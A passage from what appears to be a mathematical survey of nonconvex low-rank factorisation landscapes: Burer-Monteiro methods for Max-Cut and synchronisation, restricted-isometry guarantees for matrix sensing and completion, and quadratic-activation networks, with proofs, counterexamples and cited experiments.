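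O'Carroll and colleagues ran a standard trust-region solver on cost matrices of this type, with k = d/2 and d between 4 and 1,000. Each run started from Y plus random noise and ended either at the spurious value, cost 0, or at the global minimum. When the noise moved each vector by about 0.25, 93 of 100 runs at d = 200 and all 50 runs at d = 1,000 ended at cost 0. When it moved them by 0.3, none did at either size. At d = 4, more than half of the runs ended at cost 0 across this whole range. The region from which the solver reaches the spurious value is therefore sizeable, but every run started near Y, so the experiments give no estimate of how often a uniformly random start would end there.

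### More than d/2 columns are safe for every cost

Boumal and colleagues proved that the Max-Cut problem has no spurious second-order critical points for any cost matrix when k > d/2. If Y is a spurious second-order critical point, it has rank k, and the face around X = YYᵀ has dimension at least k(k + 1)/2 + k − d, as the previous section showed. This dimension equals k(k + 1)/2 minus the number of independent equations yᵢᵀΔyᵢ = 0. At least k of these equations are independent because k of the rows yᵢ are linearly independent, so the dimension is at most k(k + 1)/2 − k. Both bounds can hold only if 2k ≤ d. In the eight-vertex example, both equal 6.

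At d = 10,000, this guarantee requires Y to have 5,001 columns. Y then has about as many entries as X has free entries, so the factorisation saves no memory if the guarantee must hold for every cost matrix.

### How far a local minimum can be from the optimum

A spurious local minimum may still have a nearly optimal cost. Let p_min and p_max be the lowest and highest values of ⟨C, X⟩ over the feasible set of the Max-Cut SDP. Every second-order critical point with k ≥ 2 columns has cost at most

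p_min + (p_max − p_min)/(k − 1)

Montanari (2016) proved the first bound of this kind in *A Grothendieck-type inequality for local maxima*, and Mei, Misiakiewicz and colleagues (2017) proved this one in *Solving SDPs for synchronization and MaxCut problems via the Grothendieck inequality*.

The bound follows from averaging the second-order condition over random directions. Take any feasible X* and write its entries as inner products zᵢ·zⱼ of unit vectors. Draw a matrix G with independent standard normal entries, and move each row yᵢ along the part of Gzᵢ that is perpendicular to yᵢ. The curvature is non-negative for every draw and therefore on average. The average inner product of the directions for rows i and j is X*ᵢⱼ(k − 2 + Xᵢⱼ²). Since S = C − diag(μ) and the multipliers add up to ⟨C, X⟩, the averaged condition becomes

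(k − 1)⟨C, X⟩ ≤ (k − 2)⟨C, X*⟩ + ⟨C, X* ∘ X ∘ X⟩

where ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The entrywise product of positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite, and this one has ones on its diagonal, so it is feasible and its cost is at most p_max. Choosing an optimal X* gives the bound.

In the eight-vertex example the objective ranges from −3.2 to 16, so with four columns the bound allows local minima with values up to 3.2. The local minimum at Y has value 0.

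If a Max-Cut graph has non-negative weights, p_max is the cost when all the vectors are equal and the cut is zero. Every local minimum then achieves at least a fraction 1 − 1/(k − 1) of the SDP's cut value. Rounding such a minimum with Goemans and Williamson's method gives a split with expected weight at least 0.878 times that fraction of the true maximum, or about 0.79 of the maximum with 11 columns. Mei and colleagues also showed that a trust-region method reaches cost p_min + 2(p_max − p_min)/(k − 1) from any starting point in a polynomial number of steps.

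A nearly optimal cost is enough for finding a good cut, but not for recovering the optimal matrix, because a local minimum with nearly optimal cost can be quite different from that matrix. In the eight-vertex example, the optimal X has rank 1 and the X at the spurious local minimum has rank 4.

### Synchronisation without noise

Synchronisation means recovering unknown signs, angles or rotations from comparisons between pairs of items. In the simplest version, each of d items has a hidden sign xᵢ = ±1, and the data are noisy copies of the products xᵢxⱼ for some of the pairs. The cost matrix is minus the matrix of measurements, so the cost is low when items with a positive measurement have similar rows yᵢ and yⱼ. Multiplying each row yᵢ by xᵢ does not change the landscape, so we can assume that every hidden sign is 1. All rows are then equal in the correct answer.

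Without noise, Cᵢⱼ = −wᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is positive if the data include a comparison of i and j, and zero otherwise. Setting X* = **11**ᵀ in the averaged inequality gives

Σ wᵢⱼ(1 − Xᵢⱼ)(Xᵢⱼ − (k − 2)) ≥ 0

If k ≥ 3, no term in this sum is positive, and a term is zero only if Xᵢⱼ = 1 or wᵢⱼ = 0. So at every second-order critical point, compared items have equal vectors, and if the comparisons connect all the items, all the vectors are equal. Three columns are therefore enough for a connected graph of any size.

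With two columns, a term is positive whenever neighbouring vectors are less than 90 degrees apart, so the argument fails. The ring of five vertices from the previous section, where neighbouring vectors are 72 degrees apart, shows that the conclusion fails too.

When the hidden items are q-by-q rotation or reflection matrices, Y has a block of q perpendicular unit rows for each of the n items, so d = nq. McRae and Boumal (2023), in *Benign landscapes of low-dimensional relaxations for orthogonal synchronization on general graphs*, proved that k ≥ q + 2 columns rule out spurious local minima for exact measurements on any connected graph, so four columns are enough for rotations in the plane and five for rotations in space. With q + 1 columns, some connected graphs have spurious local minima.

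The threshold q + 2 has a topological explanation. Each block is a set of q perpendicular unit vectors in k dimensions. If k ≥ q + 2, any closed loop in the space of such sets can shrink to a point. With fewer columns, some loops cannot, and a long ring of items can wind around one of them, as the five vectors wind around the circle. McRae and Boumal wanted to explain why robotics solvers succeed with so few columns, and their range fits the three to five columns that Xu and colleagues needed.

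### How much noise a few columns can handle

With noisy data, the guarantee depends on the dual certificate at the correct answer. If setting all vectors equal is still optimal for the SDP, the certificate there is L = C − diag(C**1**), which satisfies L**1** = 0 and has no negative eigenvalues. For noiseless data, L is the Laplacian of the comparison graph, with the total weight at each vertex on the diagonal and minus the edge weights elsewhere. Let λ₂ be the second smallest eigenvalue of L, assumed positive, and λmax the largest.

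Replacing C by L changes only the diagonal, so it adds a constant to the cost. With X* = **11**ᵀ, the averaged inequality becomes

(k − 1)⟨L, X⟩ ≤ ⟨L, X ∘ X⟩

Let t = ‖Σyᵢ‖²/d², which lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 only when all the vectors are equal. The left side is at least (k − 1)λ₂d(1 − t), and the right side is at most λmax·d(1 − t²). If t < 1, dividing by 1 − t gives

λmax/λ₂ ≥ (k − 1)/(1 + t) > (k − 1)/2

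If the condition number of L, λmax/λ₂, is at most (k − 1)/2, every second-order critical point is optimal. This is the q = 1 case of a result in Ling's *Local Geometry Determines Global Landscape in Low-rank Factorization for Synchronization* (2023).

Rakoto Endor and Waldspurger (2024), in *Benign landscape for Burer-Monteiro factorizations of MaxCut-type semidefinite programs*, improved the condition to λmax/λ₂ < k. They minimised the condition number of L over all L for which the problem has a spurious second-order critical point. This minimisation is a convex problem, and they used a dual certificate to show that the minimum is at least k.

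The eight-vertex example shows that the improved condition cannot be relaxed further. Replacing 0.3 with a number c greater than 1/4 gives the certificate at the optimum a condition number of 4c/(4c − 1), which falls as c grows and is 6 at c = 0.3. The spurious point Y stays second-order critical up to c = 1/3, where the 3-by-3 blocks of M stop being positive definite and the condition number is 4, the number of columns.

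For signs with Gaussian noise, each measurement is xᵢxⱼ plus a random number with standard deviation σ. Summing a row of the noise gives at most about σ√(2d log d), so the nonzero eigenvalues of L lie within roughly that distance of d. The condition number is then below k if

σ < (k − 1)/(k + 1) · √(d/(2 log d))

up to lower-order terms. The square root is the largest noise at which the SDP recovers all signs exactly, and above it no algorithm should be able to. For d = 10,000 it is about 23. Two columns handle a third of that, and ten columns handle 82 per cent.

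When the data are signs and every pair is compared, two columns are enough for 10,000 items even if about 43 per cent of the signs are wrong. With two columns, gradient flow is the Kuramoto model, a standard model of coupled oscillators, so the same theorem shows that these oscillators synchronise even if many pairs repel each other.

Bandeira, Boumal and Voroninski proved a guarantee for two columns (k = 2) in 2016, but only for noise far below the SDP's limit. *Nonconvex landscapes for Z2 synchronization and graph clustering are benign* (McRae, Abdalla and colleagues, 2024) came within a constant factor of that limit but needed at least four columns. *Benign landscapes for synchronization on spheres via normalized Laplacian matrices* (McRae, 2025) removed the remaining gap by rescaling the Laplacian to even out differences between vertices.

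The condition number is a poor guide when the comparisons are sparse. On a ring of 100 items with exact data, λmax is 4 and λ₂ is about 0.004, so the theorem asks for more than 1,000 columns although three are enough. McRae and Boumal's noise bound does not have this problem because it uses only λ₂, the connectivity of the graph, and the size ‖Δ‖ of the noise matrix (its largest eigenvalue in absolute value). For k ≥ q + 3, the landscape is benign and the optimum has rank q if

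‖Δ‖ < λ₂/(√5 · Cₖ · √(nq)), where Cₖ = 2(k + q − 2)/(k − q − 2)

This bound also permits little noise. With 100 three-dimensional rotations, every pair compared, and six columns, it allows Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.005 per entry. McRae and Boumal's simulations suggest that this limit is much too pessimistic.

Ling (2026), in *Improved Global Landscape Guarantees for Low-rank Factorization in Synchronization*, raised the condition number that the guarantee for rotations covers at each k. The table gives the largest condition number covered for three-dimensional rotations (q = 3). The last column gives 2k/(q + 1), the condition number at which Ling constructed spurious second-order critical points.

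| Columns k | Ling's 2023 bound | Ling's 2026 bound | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1.17 | 1.47 | 3 |
| 8 | 1.50 | 1.92 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.83 | 2.41 | 5 |

The old bound could not be met at k = 5, because a condition number is never below 1. The new one applies for every k ≥ q + 2, and also for k = q + 1 when q = 2 or 3. Ling conjectures that the landscape is benign for condition numbers up to 2k/(q + 1). For q = 1, this is the sharp bound of Rakoto Endor and Waldspurger.

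All these noise results assume that the SDP's optimal matrix has the lowest possible rank. When noise is too high for exact recovery, the optimum is harder to describe, and the known guarantees are about accuracy. Mei and colleagues proved that, for signs observed with Gaussian noise of any level σ below √d, every local optimum is correlated with the hidden signs once k exceeds a constant that depends on σ/√d but not on d. Above √d, no method can do better than guessing.

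Anderson Ye Zhang (2025), in *Tightness of SDP and Burer-Monteiro Factorization for Phase Synchronization in High-Noise Regime*, compared the factorised problem's global optimum with the maximum-likelihood estimate of hidden angles. For any k ≥ 2, the average squared difference between the two matrices is at most of order exp(−n/8σ²), apart from a negligible term. This bound applies to the global optimum, but a search could still stop elsewhere.

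### Cost matrices with simple cuts

Synchronisation needs few columns because the correct answer has low rank and the data are consistent with it. *Simple Cuts, Simple Landscape* (Wu, 2026) gives a condition that makes no assumption about the optimum and is based on the rank-width of the cost matrix. Rank-width measures how complicated the interaction between two groups of vertices has to be.

The rank-width w of C is defined using trees whose leaves are the d vertices and whose nodes each have at most three neighbours. Removing an edge of such a tree splits the vertices into two groups, which define a block of C with rows from one group and columns from the other. The width of the tree is the largest rank of these blocks over all its edges, and w is the smallest width over all such trees. A weighted graph that is itself a tree has rank-width 1, and a ring of five or more vertices has rank-width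 2.

**Theorem.** If k ≥ 2w, every non-flat second-order critical point of the factorised Max-Cut problem is a global minimum of that problem.

The theorem does not depend on the number of vertices or require C to be generic. A critical point is flat if one can rotate the vectors, each at its own constant speed, so that the cost stays constant while X changes. The theorem excludes flat points and would be false if it included them. In the eight-vertex example, one can pair each vertex with its opposite and then join the pairs. Every cut has rank 1 because all entries of C between different pairs are −0.3. The rank-width is therefore 1, so two columns would be enough if the theorem covered flat points, but Y is spurious with four. Rotating only one opposite pair keeps the cost at 0 and changes X, so Y is flat.

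The exclusion also leaves the theorem with no points to cover if C splits into two groups of vertices with no interaction, because rotating one group relative to the other makes every point flat. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent ends at a non-flat point, so a solver still has to check the dual certificate.

The proof works up the tree from its leaves. If the block between a group and the rest has rank r, the interaction depends only on r weighted sums of the vectors on each side. For r = 1 these are single vectors u and v, and the interaction contributes −⟨u, v⟩ to the cost. At a non-flat second-order critical point, v is a positive multiple λu of u. Wu shows by induction that changing only the first group raises the cost by at least (λ/2)‖Δu‖², and changing only the second raises it by at least ‖Δv‖²/(2λ). Changing both adds the cross term −⟨Δu, Δv⟩, so the total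 change is at least

½‖√λ·Δu − Δv/√λ‖² ≥ 0

and no other feasible factor has a lower cost. For higher ranks, positive definite matrices replace λ, and the 2w columns leave enough perpendicular directions to apply the second-order condition at each step. Wu wrote this part of the proof with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and verified the theorem in the proof assistant Lean 4. The starting point was Wu's companion paper, *Simple Cuts, Simple Landscapes* (2026), which covers non-negative weights with w = 1 and k = 2.

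The theorem helps only with structured cost matrices. Any such tree has an edge with at least a third of the vertices on each side, and for a generic cost matrix the block between the two groups has full rank. A generic cost matrix therefore has rank-width w of at least d/3, so 2w is at least 2d/3, which is more than the d/2 columns that already suffice for every cost matrix.

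## Does a wider factor help to recover a low-rank matrix from measurements?

A wider factor often helps, and the width needed no longer has to grow with the number of measurements. If the measurements roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices, a fixed multiple of r* columns rules out spurious second-order critical points, however large d is. Extra columns also have drawbacks that did not arise for SDPs. They require the measurements to preserve the size of higher-rank matrices, and they can fit noise.

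### Matrix sensing and matrix completion

In matrix sensing, the unknown X* is a positive semidefinite d-by-d matrix of rank r*, and the data are m numbers bᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, X*⟩ with known matrices Aᵢ. Write 𝒜(X) for the list of the numbers ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩. The standard approach is to minimise

f(Y) = ½‖𝒜(YYᵀ) − b‖²

This objective has the form φ(YYᵀ) with φ convex, so the lemma on rank-deficient factors applies. For d = 1,000 and r* = 2, X* has 1,999 free parameters, compared with 500,500 for a general symmetric matrix, so a few thousand measurements may be enough to identify it.

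In matrix completion, each measurement is one entry of X*. The usual application is recommender systems, where the entries are users' ratings. A table of ratings is not symmetric, so it needs two factors, UVᵀ, but researchers first worked out most of the theory for the symmetric form YYᵀ.

The dimension count from the SDP sections gives a weak guarantee here. With 20,000 measurements, it requires 200 columns even if r* is 2. It also needs a small random linear term in the loss. *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO* (McRae and Zhang, 2026) describes this term as artificial and rare in practice. A better guarantee has to use some property of the measurements.

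### Restricted isometry and the condition number

The usual property is restricted isometry. The map 𝒜 has it with constant δ at rank s if

(1 − δ)‖E‖² ≤ ‖𝒜(E)‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖E‖²

for every matrix E of rank at most s. The error YYᵀ − X* has rank at most k + r*. If δ is below 1 at that rank, the loss is zero only when YYᵀ = X*. When the Aᵢ have independent Gaussian entries, suitably scaled, the property holds with high probability once m is at least of order sd/δ². For a given set of measurements, checking it is NP-hard.

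For a general convex φ, the corresponding quantity is the condition number L/μ. Here μ and L are positive constants such that the second derivative of φ along any symmetric E lies between μ‖E‖² and L‖E‖². For the sensing loss, that second derivative is ‖𝒜(E)‖², so μ = 1 − δ and L = 1 + δ, and

L/μ = (1 + δ)/(1 − δ), δ = (L − μ)/(L + μ)

A δ of 1/5 corresponds to a condition number of 3/2, a δ of 1/2 to a condition number of 3, and a δ of 2/3 to a condition number of 5. With fewer than d(d + 1)/2 measurements, some nonzero E has 𝒜(E) = 0, so μ is zero and the condition number over all matrices is infinite. Restricted isometry avoids this by considering only low-rank matrices.

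### Exact rank: a step towards the true factor

The first guarantees assumed k = r*. In 2016 Bhojanapalli, Neyshabur and Srebro proved that matrix sensing has no spurious local minima if δ is small enough. Zhang, Sojoudi and Lavaei (2019), in *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima*, credit the 2016 paper and Ge, Jin and Zheng (2017) with the condition δ < 1/5 at rank 2r*.

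A short proof tests the curvature in the direction of the true factor. Let Y be a critical point with error E = YYᵀ − X*. Let Y* be the rotated copy of the true factor nearest to Y, and let Δ = Y − Y*. The curvature of f along any direction D is

‖𝒜(YDᵀ + DYᵀ)‖² + 2⟨𝒜(E), 𝒜(DDᵀ)⟩

For D = Δ, multiplying out gives YΔᵀ + ΔYᵀ = E + ΔΔᵀ. Since the gradient is zero, 𝒜(E) is orthogonal to 𝒜(E + ΔΔᵀ), so ⟨𝒜(E), 𝒜(ΔΔᵀ)⟩ = −‖𝒜(E)‖². The curvature along Δ is therefore

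‖𝒜(ΔΔᵀ)‖² − 3‖𝒜(E)‖²

Because Y* is the nearest true factor, ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² ≤ 2‖E‖². This bound can fail if Y* is a more distant true factor. For example, if Y = −Y*, then E = 0 but Δ = −2Y*. Restricted isometry then bounds the curvature above by 2(1 + δ)‖E‖² − 3(1 − δ)‖E‖² = (5δ − 1)‖E‖². If δ < 1/5, this is negative unless E = 0, so every critical point with E ≠ 0 is a strict saddle.

The two-column example from earlier agrees with the formula. At the saddle [√2·e₁, 0], the nearest true factor is [√2·e₁, e₂] or [√2·e₁, −e₂], so ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² and ‖E‖² are both 1. The formula gives 1 − 3 = −2. The earlier example used ¼ instead of ½ in the loss, which halves this to −1, the value in its table.

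For k > r*, adding zero columns to Y* leaves the calculation unchanged, except that δ now refers to rank k + r*. The threshold stays at 1/5, so this proof shows no benefit from width.

### How a regulariser makes completion work

Matrix completion does not satisfy restricted isometry, because 𝒜(E) = 0 whenever E's only nonzero entry is at an unobserved position. We can instead assume that the observed positions are random and that X* is not concentrated in a few rows.

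In *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum* (2018, first released in 2016), Ge, Lee and Ma assume that no row of the true factor is much longer than average, a condition known as incoherence. They add the penalty λ Σᵢ max(‖yᵢ‖ − α, 0)⁴ to the loss, where yᵢ is the i-th row of Y. The penalty is zero for incoherent factors and grows quickly once a row is longer than α. All local minima of the penalised loss satisfy YYᵀ = X* if each entry is observed with probability at least C/d, where C is a polynomial in r*, log d, the incoherence and the condition number of the true factor.

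Their proof for rank 1 again uses the true factor as the test direction. Suppose first that every entry is observed and X* = x*x*ᵀ with ‖x*‖ = 1. At a second-order critical point y:

- The gradient's inner product with y is zero, so ⟨y, x*⟩² = ‖y‖⁴.
- The curvature along x* is non-negative, so ‖y‖² + 2⟨y, x*⟩² ≥ 1, which gives ‖y‖² ≥ 1/3.
- The gradient's inner product with x* is zero, so ⟨y, x*⟩(1 − ‖y‖²) = 0. By the other two facts ⟨y, x*⟩ is not zero, so ‖y‖ = 1 and y = ±x*.

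Each fact comes from a sum over the entries of the matrix. A random sample of entries estimates such a sum well if it isn't dominated by a few entries, and the penalty keeps the search among factors that meet this condition. Ge and colleagues chose this argument over a shorter one based on eigenvectors because the eigenvectors of a matrix with missing entries are hard to control.

### The sharp limit at exact rank

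The threshold of 1/5 was not the best possible. Zhang and colleagues proved that for r* = k = 1 the exact limit is δ = 1/2, or L/μ = 3. A two-variable problem shows what goes wrong beyond it. Let X* be the 2-by-2 matrix with a single 1 in the top left corner, and let

φ = ½(3E₁₁² + 3E₂₂² + 4E₁₁E₂₂ + 10E₁₂²), where E = X − X*

Its condition number is 5. With one column (a, b), the loss is

f(a, b) = ½(3(a² − 1)² + 3b⁴ − 4b² + 14a²b²)

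The global minima are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with loss 0. The point (0, √(2/3)) is a strict local minimum with loss 5/6. At this point the column points in the wrong direction, and tilting it towards the correct one creates an off-diagonal entry ab, which φ penalises heavily. If we replace the 5 with a general condition number L/μ, the corresponding point is a local minimum exactly when L/μ > 3.

Zhang and colleagues report that stochastic gradient descent failed 12 per cent of the time on an earlier counterexample with δ = 1/2. They also showed that a good starting point can compensate for a larger δ. For r* = 1 and δ ≥ 0.787, any descent method that reaches a second-order critical point recovers X* if its starting loss is below (1 − δ)² times the loss at zero.

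### Why more columns tolerate a worse condition number

In 2022 Zhang extended the limit of 3 to every r* with k = r*, and showed that width removes it.

**Theorem.** Suppose φ has condition number L/μ over all symmetric matrices and its minimiser over positive semidefinite matrices has rank r*. If k ≥ r* and

k > ¼(L/μ − 1)² r*

then every second-order critical point of φ(YYᵀ) is a global minimum.

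With L/μ = 5, this means more than four times the true rank. A slightly weaker version, with (L/μ)² in place of (L/μ − 1)², has a short proof. Let Y be a second-order critical point and X = YYᵀ. Let s be the smallest eigenvalue of YᵀY and w a corresponding unit eigenvector. Then Yw has squared length s, the smallest of any unit combination of Y's columns.

1. Move along uwᵀ, where u is perpendicular to the columns of Y. The cross terms in X have squared size 2s‖u‖², so the curvature is at most 2uᵀ∇φ(X)u + 2Ls‖u‖². Since it cannot be negative, uᵀ∇φ(X)u ≥ −Ls‖u‖². If s = 0, this is the spare-column argument.
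2. Since ∇φ(X)Y = 0, only the part X⊥ of X* that is perpendicular to Y's columns contributes to ⟨∇φ(X), X*⟩. Adding up step 1 over X⊥ gives ⟨∇φ(X), X*⟩ ≥ −Ls·trace(X⊥).
3. Strong convexity gives μ‖X − X*‖² ≤ ⟨∇φ(X), X − X*⟩. As ⟨∇φ(X), X⟩ = 0, the right side is at most Ls·trace(X⊥).
4. Suppose X* is entirely perpendicular to Y's columns. All k nonzero eigenvalues of X are at least s, so ‖X − X*‖² ≥ ks² + ‖X*‖² ≥ 2√k·s‖X*‖. Since X* has rank r*, its trace is at most √r*·‖X*‖. Together these give s·trace(X⊥) ≤ ½√(r*/k)·‖X − X*‖². McRae and Zhang show that this bound holds in all other cases too.

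If X ≠ X*, steps 3 and 4 imply μ ≤ ½L√(r*/k), so k ≤ ¼(L/μ)²r*. The more columns a spurious point has, the shorter the shortest combination of those columns is relative to the error. Redirecting that combination adds only small cross terms, so the point can remain spurious only if φ penalises cross terms very heavily. For L/μ = 5, this proof requires more than 6.25r* columns, and Zhang's sharper estimate reduces the requirement to more than 4r*.

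Zhang also constructed a counterexample whenever r* ≤ k < d and k ≤ ¼(L/μ − 1)² + r* − 1. For r* = 1, this bound matches the theorem. For r* = 2 and L/μ = 5, it left k = 6, 7 and 8 open. McRae and Zhang closed this gap with quadratic losses that have L/μ = 1 + 2√(k/r*) and a spurious second-order critical point, for every k ≥ r* and d ≥ k + r*. The columns of Y at that point are perpendicular to X* and all have the same length, as in the two-variable example.

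### An experiment with one extra column

Zhang ran accelerated gradient descent on one of the counterexamples, with d = 5, r* = 2 and a spurious point at k = 3. Each run started within 0.05 of that point. With three columns, about 95 of 100 runs stayed there. With four columns, all 100 reached the global minimum.

By the lemma, the extra column turns the known trap into a strict saddle. However, the theorem does not cover this run, because the loss has L/μ = 1 + 2√2, or about 3.8, and the theorem then requires k > 4. The four-column problem could therefore still have a spurious point elsewhere. Since every run started beside the known trap, the experiment also gives no estimate of how often a random start would fail with three columns.

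### When widening creates a trap

With fewer than d(d + 1)/2 measurements, the theorem needs a version based on restricted isometry. McRae and Zhang proved that there are no spurious second-order critical points if, at rank k + r*,

δ < 1/(1 + √(r*/k))

The limit on δ is 1/2 for k = r*, 2/3 for k = 4r* and 3/4 for k = 9r*. It also holds for UVᵀ, where earlier results needed either a smaller δ or an extra term to keep the two factors balanced. But a wider factor raises the rank at which δ is measured, and δ never decreases as that rank rises. If δ grows faster than the limit, widening the factor makes the landscape worse.

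McRae and Zhang built measurements for which this happens. They weigh all matrices equally except in one direction G, which combines X* with a spurious matrix of rank 4 and is strongly damped. Only a matrix of rank 5 can line up fully with G, so matrices of lower rank are affected less. For r* = 1 and an overall condition number of 6, their formulas give:

| Columns k | Condition number at rank k + 1 | Must be below 1 + 2√k | Landscape |
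|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.09 | 3 | benign |
| 2 | 2.67 | 3.83 | benign |
| 3 | 3.69 | 4.46 | benign |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | has a spurious local minimum |
| 5 | 6 | 5.47 | no guarantee |
| 6 | 6 | 5.90 | no guarantee |
| 7 | 6 | 6.29 | benign |

A search with the correct rank always succeeds on this problem, while one with four columns can fail.

McRae and Zhang saw the same pattern with random measurements, which suggests it is not peculiar to hand-made examples. They took 475 noiseless Gaussian measurements of a 50-by-51 matrix of rank 2, which has 198 free parameters. Over 50 random draws, local search from random starts recovered the matrix with k = 2 columns, sometimes failed with slightly more, and succeeded again with many more. They do not yet have an explanation.

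When δ at rank 2r* is between 1/2 and about 0.71, convex programming recovers X*, but the factorised problem with k = r* may have a spurious local minimum. The usual remedy is to add columns to the factor, which works if δ barely increases with rank. For instance, k = 6r* works if δ ≤ 0.707 at rank 7r*. Without such a bound at higher rank, adding columns may not help.

Width can also help where restricted isometry fails, as in phase retrieval, which recovers a signal from the magnitudes of linear measurements and where X* has rank 1. *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval* (2026) proves that k of order log⁵(2d) is enough for a benign landscape with one type of optical measurement. This result is mostly of interest for very large d, since log⁵(2d) is about 95,000 at d = 10,000 and only drops below d at around 500,000.

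### Completion problems with exponentially many traps

The guarantee of Ge and colleagues assumes that the observed positions are random. For fixed positions, completion can fail badly even when the answer is unique and easy to compute. An example is X* = x*x*ᵀ with x* = (1, ε, 1) for a small ε > 0, where only the entry X₁₃ (and its mirror image) is missing. The observed entries determine x* up to sign through x₁ = √X₁₁, x₂ = X₁₂/x₁ and x₃ = X₂₃/x₂.

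With a one-column factor, the loss has a spurious local minimum near (1, 0, −1). Four of the observed entries are wrong by about ε and one by ε², so with ε = 0.1 the sum of squared errors is only about 0.04. But the completed entry is about −1 instead of 1. To correct it, the third coordinate would have to pass through zero, which raises the loss.

*Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems* (Yalcin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extends this to larger matrices. The vector alternates between entries near 1 and entries near 0, and the observed positions are the diagonal and its neighbours. Every choice of signs for the large entries then gives a local minimum. For d = 20 there are at least 1,024 local minima, of which two are global. Gradient flow from a Gaussian start reaches a global minimum with probability of order 2^(−d/2). Other patterns of observed positions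 give at least 2^(d−1) − 2 spurious minima, and the penalty on long rows does not remove them.

Observing more entries can create spurious minima. In the three-by-three case, if X₁₁ and X₃₃ are also hidden, every second-order critical point is a global minimum. Yalcin and colleagues prove the same result when the observed entries fill one row and the matching column, and show that also observing the diagonal brings the spurious minima back.

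By the lemma, a second column turns the spurious local minimum near (1, 0, −1) into a strict saddle, because the third row can now rotate towards the first instead of passing through zero. Recovery may still be slow. If the first and third rows are perpendicular unit vectors and the second is ε times their sum, the only error in the observed entries is ε² in X₂₂. With ε = 0.1, the loss is 0.0001 even though the unobserved entry X₁₃ is 0 instead of 1.

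### Global minima that are not the true matrix

With noisy data b = 𝒜(X*) + ξ, even a global minimum may be far from X*, because extra columns can fit the noise ξ. In the simplest case, every entry is observed once with noise. The best factor with k columns then keeps the k largest positive eigenvalues of the noisy matrix, and only r* of these come from X*.

McRae and Zhang bound the damage for every second-order critical point. Let h be the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix ΣξᵢAᵢ, and add weight decay λ‖Y‖² to the loss. The error ‖YYᵀ − X*‖ is then at most

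(6√r*·λ + √(k + r*)·max(h − λ, 0)) / (δ_max − δ)

where δ_max is the limit 1/(1 + √(r*/k)). Without weight decay, the bound grows as √(k + r*). With λ = h, the dependence on k in the numerator disappears, so a wide factor loses nothing in accuracy as long as δ stays well below the limit. The catch is that λ has to match the noise level. At k = r*, the condition δ < 1/2 also improves on the δ < 1/3 of an earlier bound by Ma and Sojoudi, which *Over-parameterization Is Neither Robust nor Fragile in Matrix Sensing* (2026) summarises.

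Ma and Fattahi (2023), in *Can Learning Be Explained By Local Optimality In Low-rank Matrix Recovery?*, studied the sum of absolute errors, a loss that tolerates a few grossly wrong measurements. They asked whether a true factor, meaning any Y with YYᵀ = X*, is a minimum of this loss when k > r* and some measurements are noisy. In matrix sensing, every true factor is a strict saddle when m is between roughly dr* and dk, and a global minimum when m is above roughly dk. The number of measurements needed to make the true factors minima therefore grows with the chosen width rather than the true rank.

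In symmetric completion, if one observed diagonal entry has positive noise, no true factor is a minimum, even if k = r* + 1 and every entry is observed. A true factor can be rotated so that one column is zero. Putting a small number t in row i of that column then adds t² to the noisy entry Xᵢᵢ. This brings Xᵢᵢ closer to its observed value and changes no other entry, so the loss falls.

Yet in simulations by Ma and Fattahi with d = k = 40 and r* = 2, a gradient-type method with a small random initialisation still converged to X*. X* was not a minimum in these simulations, so the landscape cannot explain the convergence, which depends on the path the method takes from its small starting point.

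## Why is training a network with quadratic activations the same kind of problem?

A network with one hidden layer of units that square their inputs fits a matrix X = YYᵀ to its training data, where the columns of Y are the hidden units' weight vectors. The argument about rank-deficient factors and the dimension count for SDPs apply to this problem with only small changes, but the restricted isometry results for matrix sensing rarely apply.

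### From hidden units to a matrix

Hidden unit j multiplies the input x, a list of d numbers, by its weights wⱼ, adds up the products and squares the sum. If the network's output is the plain sum of its k hidden units, then

Σⱼ (wⱼ·x)² = Σⱼ xᵀwⱼwⱼᵀx = xᵀYYᵀx = ⟨xxᵀ, X⟩

where w₁, …, wₖ are the columns of Y. The output is quadratic in the weights but linear in X. Given training examples x₁, …, xₘ with labels b₁, …, bₘ, and a loss ℓ(output, label) that is convex in the output, training minimises

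L(Y) = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢᵀYYᵀxᵢ, bᵢ) + (λ/2)‖Y‖²

The last term is weight decay and equals (λ/2) trace(X), so L(Y) = φ(X) for a convex function φ. With the squared loss and no weight decay, this is matrix sensing with rank-one measurement matrices Aᵢ = xᵢxᵢᵀ. With a single hidden unit, it is phase retrieval.

The restricted isometry theorems of the previous section do not suit rank-one measurements. For independent standard Gaussian inputs, the average of (xᵀEx)² is 2‖E‖² + trace(E)². *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to measure the distance between two networks. Since trace(E)² can be as large as s‖E‖² for a matrix of rank s, the condition number at that rank is 1 + s/2, even with unlimited data. McRae and Zhang's theorem requires a condition number below 1 + 2√(k/r*) at rank s = k + r*. No width satisfies this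 if r* is 2 or more and k + r* is at most d. Guarantees for quadratic networks therefore rely on the number of units, without assumptions about the quality of the measurements.

### At least as many units as inputs

Du and Lee (2018) proved two theorems about this loss in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*. In both, every output weight is fixed at 1 and only the hidden weights change.

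**Theorem.** If k ≥ d, the landscape of L is benign for any training examples and labels, any twice continuously differentiable convex loss ℓ and any amount of weight decay.

This is the corollary for k ≥ d from the section on spare columns, applied to the φ above. Du and Lee present the theorem as a minor generalisation of earlier results, which either needed k ≥ d + 1 or covered only the squared loss. The squared-loss result is from *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks* (Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee, 2017).

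With the squared loss and some weight decay, L is a polynomial that tends to infinity as the weights grow. The line-search method of Muşat and Boumal therefore reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point. Without weight decay, a minimum may not exist; for example, if every training example has the same class label, the logistic loss can keep falling as the outputs grow.

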